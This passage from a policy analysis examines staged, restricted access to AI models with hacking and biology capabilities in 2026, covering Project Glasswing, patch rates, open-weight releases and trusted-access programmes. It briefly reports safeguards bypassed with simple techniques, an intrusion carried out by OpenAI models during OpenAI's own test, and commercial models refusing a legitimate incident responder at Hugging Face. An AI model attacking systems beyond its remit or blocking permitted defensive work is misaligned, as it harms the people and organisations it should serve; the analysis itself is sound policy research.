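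OpenAI released Astra to Daybreak organisations first in September, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

By November the two companies had arrived at similar systems, each with a filtered public model and a more permissive one for vetted applicants. OpenAI had also begun staging access within its top tier, giving GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers first.

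### Open weights: short holds and missing skills

A developer of open weights can use all five settings only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said in a blog post that the weights would be public "in two weeks" (quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*). In the meantime, Z.ai offered the model through its own services and planned to complete security assessments, strengthen the safeguards and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. A governance researcher in Beijing told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

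Two weeks is not long to repair software. If repairs take 63 days on average and follow the same random pattern as in the previous section, vendors would have fixed about a fifth of the flaws reported on the first day. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. The time spent on safeguards also achieved little, since Anthropic's testers later got past them with simple techniques. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication. *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the published model, has shown more than 400,000 downloads in one month.

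Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights. This gap was even shorter, and on the same assumptions it would leave time for about a sixth of repairs. Such a gap also makes the developer the only seller for a short time, so it doesn't by itself show that the developer delayed release for safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. For an open-weight model, any lasting restrictions have to be built into the model before its weights are published.

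Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing attack material from its training data. Unlike a filter, a missing skill stays missing when someone copies the model, and nobody can restore it with a clever prompt. But defenders lose the skill too, and Moonshot can't switch it back on for a hospital's security team. The effect was also modest. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model failed twice as often as before but still succeeded four times out of five.

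This approach has two limits. People with the right data and enough computing power can train the skill back in, just as Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through further training alone. Hacking ability can also come from general coding training, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, but reported that the ability developed faster than it had expected. A developer may therefore be unable to remove much more of this ability without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

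### Ending a stage on a date or on a result

Z.ai gave a date for the end of its first stage. Anthropic and OpenAI made wider access depend on results. Anthropic was waiting for robust safeguards, and Fortune reports that OpenAI said it would expand advanced hacking access to Astra once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". None of these conditions required defenders to have repaired anything.

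A fixed date for widening access is easy to check. Defenders can plan around it, slow vendors have a reason to hurry, and the developer can't quietly extend its early customers' advantage. But the date may come before the flaws are fixed. Waiting for a result, such as "vendors have shipped tested patches for the serious flaws the model found", would avoid this problem, though one slow vendor could then delay access for everyone else. The developer might also be tempted to look for fewer flaws. If the result is vaguer, such as "the right calibration", outsiders can't tell whether the developer has met it.

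Commey's formula from the previous section allows a rough comparison between a fixed window and waiting until defenders have finished. In the first example, waiting for defenders is clearly better, because it would raise their chance of success from 50 to 56 per cent and shorten the average delay from six months to slightly under five. In the bleaker example, where attackers were much faster than defenders, it would barely raise the chance of success and would lengthen the public's average wait from one year to two.

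A developer could avoid most of that wait by also ending the stage when attackers get a substitute. In the formula, this doesn't change the chances of success, because defenders who haven't finished by then are already too late. The average hold falls to under three months in both examples.

In practice, the trigger for ending a stage would have to be a substitute that everyone can get, such as comparable open weights. A developer may never learn that a spy agency has stolen its model, and if it did, releasing the model in response would give the capability to all the opportunists who still lacked it. Even comparable open weights may be harder to use than a hosted model, so ending the stage the day they appear would still help some attackers. The developer could instead respond by admitting many more defenders while keeping its filters on for the public.

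## What restricted access achieved in 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a dangerous capability before anyone else has it. Anthropic expected others to build models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, and it wanted the maintainers of important software to fix its flaws before then. It kept the model from the public because, as it wrote in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

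The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The thousand-run search of OpenBSD had cost under $20,000, so $100 million in credits could pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size, but not for volunteers' time checking the results.

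The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The new partners had less time than that to prepare, at least against browser exploits, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months after they were added. They also had to spend some of that time meeting Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

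### Finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical in severity) in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but there were indirect signs of progress, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches.

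Anthropic published much more detail about its own scans of open-source software. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as serious. The table shows what happened to those 6,202 in the next steps.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
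| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the findings that were checked, 91 per cent were real flaws but only 62 per cent were serious, so the model often overstated severity. If the unchecked findings were equally reliable, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The 530 reports included 175 unchecked findings, sent to maintainers who had asked for them, so not all of the reports came from the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

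Some of the flaws were very dangerous. In wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate to customers. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

The model found flaws faster than people could fix them because it sped up only the search. After that, a person at Anthropic or one of six security firms had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then had to design a patch that didn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and other people were already flooding them with low-quality AI-written reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

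Attackers may find a flaw while its report is delayed. But a volunteer who receives fifty reports in a week won't produce fifty patches, and may overlook the worst flaw. The request for slower reporting was reasonable, provided that Anthropic sent the most dangerous flaws first, as it says it tries to do.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows for a fix, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also reported that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch. If that average covers only bugs already patched, it leaves out the slower ones still unpatched, which were the great majority in May.

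Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product Claude Security, which then ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the same date, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches, at all levels of severity, for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The comparison is rough because one group's flaws may have been harder to fix, but it suggests that people who can change the code may do more good with a weaker model than people who can only report flaws do with a stronger one.

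### From May to November

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it finds in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals for 22 May, which can be compared with the totals Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November. Both sets cover flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with the 530 reports and 75 patches above.

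| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over those months, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while its total of patches grew by about three a day.

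Anthropic's explanation that it was too early to expect many patches in May accounts for only part of the shortfall. By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw it had reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60 per cent of them would still have had no known patch. Some of the unpatched reports were probably duplicates, false alarms or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

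Anthropic's most persistent critic has been VulnCheck, a security firm that sells data on vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why another count is 629. VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, though neither measures how many users have installed the patches.

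Anthropic's ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of Anthropic's own. Anthropic had counted some bugs twice, and in November it lowered three of its published totals for this reason. VulnCheck also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That would matter because attackers could be rediscovering the flaws too, but the duplicates aren't evidence of how quickly outsiders rediscover them.

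The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of findings are real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that security firms have reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much worse. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings and was left with one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports that the curl project has published, it rejected 19, accepted six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine.

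Curl's rejection rate may not be typical of other projects. But the burden on maintainers is growing, because Anthropic has started to leave more of the checking to them. In October it launched a scanner that open-source projects can request. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. Later that month curl, which was receiving a very large number of reports from all sources, began accepting reports of low- or medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can also read them.

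Sending a finished repair with each report may work better. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative works with maintainers from the discovery of a flaw to the release of the patch. It has developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers have accepted 458 of them (69 per cent), according to 24-ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*, an Albanian summary of American reporting. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. Both organisations' figures are self-reported, and neither organisation has tried to cover as much software as Anthropic. But both rates are so far above 12 per cent that the quality of what maintainers receive probably explains some of the gap.

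Anthropic has moved in the same direction, setting up a $35 million fund in August for groups that patch open-source software or automate the patching. The fund provides credits for using Claude, so it helps projects where the model can write the patch more than those that need another experienced person to review it.

### A leak and a refusal

Restricted access also depends on keeping unauthorised people out, and Glasswing failed at this almost immediately. In April, a small group interested in unreleased AI models got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Fortune (2026). The group had used the model continuously since its release, though reportedly not for attacks, and still had access when the story came out. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI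 in Vendor Breach* adds that there was no evidence of any effect on Anthropic's core systems.

The breach seems to have done little damage, but that was because of who got in. A criminal group with the same access would have had Mythos Preview within days of the defenders, leaving its victims almost no head start. The incident also makes expansion look riskier. If every organisation in a scheme had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), a scheme with 50 members would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak each year, and one with 200 members would have an 87 per cent chance. Anthropic's security requirements for new partners lower the chance for each member, but they have to lower it by about three-quarters to offset quadrupling the membership.

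During the Hugging Face intrusion in July, safeguards caused the opposite problem by blocking a legitimate defender. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records, so the company's security team used GLM-5.2 instead.

Fortune (2026) reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By running an open-weight model on its own machines, Hugging Face also avoided sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data outside the company.

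The filters on public models caused the problem in this episode. Critics of restriction sometimes blame the withholding of powerful models, but the team was asking Opus and Fable for help and didn't need anything as strong as Mythos. Anthropic already had a programme that reduced these filters for verified security professionals, and verification in advance might have solved the problem. But a company that has never had a serious intrusion has little reason to apply, and it can't wait for approval in the middle of one. Until developers can approve a defender within minutes, it is sensible for a security team to keep a downloaded open-weight model ready.

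The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack came from OpenAI's own test, so no access scheme for customers could have stopped it. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models did. According to OpenAI (2026), it also asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

### Gold Eagle

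An executive order of 2 June directed the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for the many flaws that AI was discovering, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for network defence. It is meant to coordinate who scans what, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. Companies take part voluntarily, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains, and the order does not require anyone to report a flaw.

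A clearinghouse would help because Anthropic alone, scanning with its own models, produced more than 1,600 duplicates. If OpenAI, Google and a dozen security firms scan the same projects, a maintainer could receive reports of the same bug from all of them. In August CISA released a tool that collects reports, validates them and removes duplicates before they enter its existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

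No agency appears to have published a count of the flaws it has helped to fix. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws at a speed and scale "never seen before", but gave no figures. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called such promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. In late October, a CISA official, Jay Gazlay, said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. CISA has also lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, so fewer people are left to act on the flaws the software sorts.

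Gazlay's most useful point, made in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, was that defenders can safely ignore most vulnerabilities. He argued that agencies should concentrate on systems that face the internet and flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This makes Glasswing's low repair rate less alarming, provided the unrepaired flaws are the harmless ones. It also makes the number of findings a poor measure of success for either programme.

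Hurried repairs can cause problems too. Security staff worked overtime through a wave of newly discovered flaws that they called "Black October". In November an internal communications system at the National Security Agency went down, and the director of national intelligence said the agency had been applying patches for a flaw found with heavy help from AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that this was the only outage that month that anyone had publicly tied to AI. Airlines, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had trouble at about the same time, and many people suspected a common cause, but Microsoft and JPMorgan blamed ordinary faults and the aviation regulator had not identified a cause.

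### Did the head start protect anyone?

Restricted access very probably helped Mozilla secure Firefox. Before any comparable model was available for download, Mozilla had fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Opus 4.6 had found far fewer, so access to the restricted model seems to have added a lot. Other large partners had the staff to do the same, although they have published less about it.

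The answer is less encouraging for open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the ledger's entries on 8 September, shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Anthropic had marked 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not fixed. The ledger misses some patches, as the later gap between 217 and 629 shows, and GLM-5.3 could not necessarily find or exploit all of these flaws. But maintainers still had not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them when this partial substitute became public.

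Nobody can observe the attacks that Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because the patches arrived in time, or because attackers had plenty of older flaws to use and didn't need new ones. The second explanation fits Gazlay's remark that intruders still get in with tools they already know.

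Comparing partners with everyone else wouldn't show whether early access helped either. Anthropic picked organisations that run critical software, and many of them already had large security teams. They would probably have fixed more flaws than a small hospital even without Mythos Preview. When Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, it could have made a fairer comparison by admitting them in random order over a few months and comparing those already admitted with those still waiting. Some water companies would have had to wait for the sake of the experiment, but some organisations have to wait under any scheme that can't admit everyone on the first day.

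Most of the figures also come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that its model is powerful and its caution worthwhile. Outsiders can check some of them. Patches to open-source code are public, and Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint for each flaw in its ledger, so anyone can later confirm that the company hasn't altered its description. The larger claim, of 10,000 flaws in partners' own software, is harder to check because companies often fix their products without explaining what was wrong.

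Researchers could still measure how much the head start helped. They could have GLM-5.3 search the April 2026 versions of widely used programs for flaws it can exploit, then count how many of those flaws Glasswing's partners had repaired by the day GLM-5.3's weights were released. Anyone who downloaded the model could otherwise have used it to exploit those repaired flaws. Firefox would be a good place to start because its old versions and repairs are public and Epoch AI has already built the tools for testing attacks on it.

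## Delay or resilience: hacking compared with biology

A developer or government may delay access to a dangerous capability to keep it from people who would misuse it for as long as possible, or to gain time to build defences that will still work once those people have it. When a comparable model becomes available to download, a delay with the first aim has failed, while a delay with the second has succeeded to the extent that the defences are ready.

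### Keeping it away or getting ready

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for nonproliferation, a policy borrowed from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They want to keep AI that could help cause mass casualties away from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop people smuggling them. Developers would guard their model weights, build safeguards and check who their customers are. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to stop a superpower from stealing a model, because the necessary security would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They worry more about published weights, which terrorists could use too.

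Their argument depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. They would let a technology spread if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They say it is debatable what to do when attackers have the advantage but the harm stays local. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids, and that either kind of attack could end in catastrophe.

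The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but thinks restriction can't hold for long. She argues that a government trying to control the most advanced models at any given time can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but that a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is harder to control because it gets cheaper every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

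Toner asks what nuclear controls would look like if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would use the delay as an adaptation buffer, the period between the first clear sign of a capability and its wide availability. The idea is broader than a defender-first window, because much of the work she has in mind, such as teaching water companies what attacks to expect or planning how an economy would recover from one, needs no access to the model. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and limited restrictions do so by postponing its end. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one biological danger, models that help novices make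 known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, though Toner takes them to want restriction indefinitely. Toner herself supports holding back open releases for a while. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do if the defences aren't ready when the capability becomes cheap. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban, with no end date, on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Toner would rather put the effort into the defences, though she admits that they may not be ready in time if AI advances very fast.

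### Reducing harm when attackers have the model

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan those defences. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. The same distinction exists in climate policy, where cutting emissions limits warming and building sea walls limits the damage from a given amount of warming.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, others get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and further damage follows. Restricting a model limits access, while adaptation acts on the dangerous use, the initial harm and the further damage. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed. The table gives examples for hacking from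 Bernardi and colleagues, and sorts some of Toner's suggestions for biology in the same way.

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | Find and patch flaws | Develop vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy | Give hospitals backup power, rehearse restarting the grid | Detect outbreaks early, stockpile protective equipment |

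Modest measures at several stages of an attack can together greatly reduce the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 40 attacks a year on a country's hospitals, a quarter succeed, and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $100 million. If better policing cuts the attempts to 30, patching cuts the success rate to a fifth, and good backups halve the cost of each success, the total falls to $30 million. Withholding a model from half the attackers might cut the total to $50 million, but only until they found a substitute, while the other measures would keep working.

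Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They treat it as compatible with restriction, and one of their recommendations is that AI companies release models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

### What restriction costs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that serious nonproliferation would require extraordinary state powers. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it acts on harm not yet demonstrated, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Having government experts test a model before release ranks low on this scale, while banning open weights or licensing every release ranks much higher.

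They expect governments to keep adding restrictions. Each time a restricted ability appears in cheaper models, officials will have to either give up or restrict something more, and they will face the same choice with the next technology. The American government once treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and online banking now depends on encryption.

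Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer by proposing a ban on open models with a virologist's skills, which would leave most open models alone. But even a narrow ban would get harder to enforce as such models became cheaper to train, a problem Toner raises.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it odd inputs, as evidence that society can cope without such powers. Fuzzers have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and although anyone can download them, they became a standard tool of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because fuzzers mostly find crashes and leave a person to work out how to exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview gave engineers without security training a working exploit overnight. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the early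 internet had a painful period when teenagers could knock major websites offline.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies a similar argument to Anthropic's restrictions. It warns that gated releases concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and argues that the effort spent on them should go into patching and infrastructure. While the US government was tightening control over Mythos, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the cyber-defence agency CISA. The proposed cut is a good reason to doubt the government's priorities, but it's weaker evidence that restricting models diverts effort from defence, because a government can restrict a model and fund CISA in the same year.

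Governments also favor restriction over resilience because it is politically easier. A government can restrict a model with one order to one company, while protecting hospitals takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government does badly. They mean this as a case for better government, but it also supports the best reply to the resilience-first view, which is that resilience takes time to build. Even if its government is committed to resilience, a hospital can't replace its old systems in the week a model comes out, and restriction may be the only way to give it longer.

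Resilience advocates mostly accept this for short delays. The Stimson Center allows that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that giving defenders more time can help them. The remaining dispute is over how much a few months can achieve. Glasswing's low repair rate for open-source software suggests that repairs take longer than the delay allowed and that delay alone doesn't get them done.

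### Repairs take months and medicines take years

In software, a patch removes a specific flaw for everyone who installs it, so defenders benefit directly from early access to a model that finds flaws. This benefit doesn't settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. They include the arguments that attackers need only one success and that defenders can watch and redesign their own networks. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to the whole field.

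Biology has no close equivalent of a patch. Knowing how a virus might become more dangerous doesn't make anybody immune to it. Someone has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug while the virus copies itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from identifying a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years.

Commey's formula for a race between attackers and defenders shows how much the defenders' speed matters. Suppose attackers take a year on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and the developer never releases it. Defenders finish first 85 per cent of the time if they need 63 days to repair a software flaw, but only 9 per cent of the time if they need ten years to develop a drug. Development can go much faster in an emergency. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the outbreak,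 but the disease had killed more than a million people by then.

A few months' delay is therefore long enough to fix a browser but far too short to develop most medicines. Some biological defences are quicker to put in place. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA needs no scientific breakthrough, and it would hinder an attacker whichever model he had used. Kapoor and Narayanan stress steps like this because a biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Any delay in biology should be used first to introduce these checks.

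Defence against hacking is also fast in some places and slow in others. Hendrycks and colleagues say that frequently updated software such as Chrome can hold up fairly well, while critical infrastructure may go unpatched for decades. Some machines can't be shut down for an update, and some run programs whose makers have gone out of business. Giving software companies a longer head start does little for a water plant with such machines. The plant would do better to use the time to disconnect them from the internet or practise running without them.

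These differences affect who should get early access. Thousands of organisations maintain software that others depend on, and each has to find or at least repair its own flaws. An early-access scheme for a hacking model should therefore admit more organisations quickly, and it can end once the important repairs are in place or attackers have a good substitute for the model.

Far fewer people need a model's dangerous capabilities to protect others in biology than in hacking. One team that develops a vaccine can protect millions of people who never use the model. A company that screens DNA orders has to recognise dangerous sequences but doesn't have to design them, and a hospital can stockpile masks without a model. The case for limiting access to a small group is therefore stronger in biology. So is the case for a long restriction, since the defences that would make wide access safe may be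 years away.

But many of the scientists left out want to cure cancer or heart disease, so they aren't defenders in this sense, though their work may need the same skills. Restricting a hacking model mainly harms the organisations that remain unprotected, while restricting a biology model mainly harms patients whose treatments arrive later. Those patients are easy to overlook because nobody can identify who would have lived if a drug had come two years sooner.

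There is also less evidence in biology. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site summarising a TIME article, quotes two specialists. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience says that a hacking model is easy to test because one can see whether it breaks into existing systems. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that frequent cyberattacks provide plenty of data, while there is no comparable data on biological attacks. A long period without biological attacks therefore can't show whether a restriction worked or was never necessary, which makes it hard to know when to lift one.

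### The bird flu papers

Scientists and governments argued over selective access to dangerous biology well before AI was involved. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic, so that health officials could watch for warning signs in wild strains. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

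The US government, which had funded the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the government to set up a way to give those details to scientists who needed them to protect public health. The journals took the request seriously, but *Science* would cooperate only if there was a real plan for sharing the details.

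No such plan emerged. In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused this kind of work, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including both lead scientists, to discuss the papers. The group doubted that anyone could quickly build a system to decide which scientists in which countries should get the details and to keep those details secret. Most of them favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

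At the end of March the American board met again, reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clearer what the experiments had and hadn't shown, including that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Members also considered the papers' value for monitoring wild strains and the lack of a workable way to share the details selectively. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had biased the meeting towards publication. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

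Nobody tried selective access, so the reversal isn't evidence that it was a bad idea. The board recommended a trusted access programme before one existed, and a few months during a public row was too little time to start one. Selective access is easier when a model runs on a company's servers. A scientist who receives the missing pages of a paper can forward them to anybody, but a company can let a scientist ask a model some questions and not others. The company still has to decide which scientists to trust.

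### Biology models for approved scientists

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model helps scientists reason about genes and proteins, search databases and plan experiments. In one test on unpublished data, the best of its ten attempts at predicting what RNA sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. At first, OpenAI offered it only to US business customers that did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had controls against misuse and limited use to approved staff. Everyone else could use a set of free research tools with OpenAI's ordinary models.

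Eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait until 11 September. The delay for foreign scientists revived a problem from 2012. Batalis said in April that it is harder to define who is a legitimate researcher outside American institutions, though this doesn't mean that researchers there are less trustworthy.

OpenAI has since divided access by need. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for more advanced biology. Discovery users get an older model with stricter monitoring and must pass a separate review to move to Research. Only some Research organisations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Labs at American universities can apply through a separate plan, but approval for one lab doesn't cover the rest of its university.

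Anthropic began with a much blunter restriction, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June. This let it release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for better filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against, so someone planning an attack could pass the work off as vaccine research. In August Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Patients and doctors could then get far more help, but professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

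Anthropic treated hacking differently. From September, it let anyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. This gives ordinary defenders the help they need most while withholding help that attackers need. Nobody has found a similar dividing line in biology, where a drug designer and an attacker may need help with the same step.

Anthropic's alternative for biologists was a trusted access programme called the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it planned in June and built with the US government. The original plan was to remove the biology and chemistry filters for a few researchers but keep the hacking filters, since a vaccine developer doesn't need to break into networks. On 27 August Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, though biologists and chemists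 could initially use them only with the weaker Opus models. R&D World reports that the programme at first admitted selected American organisations by invitation. Life scientists can now apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2.

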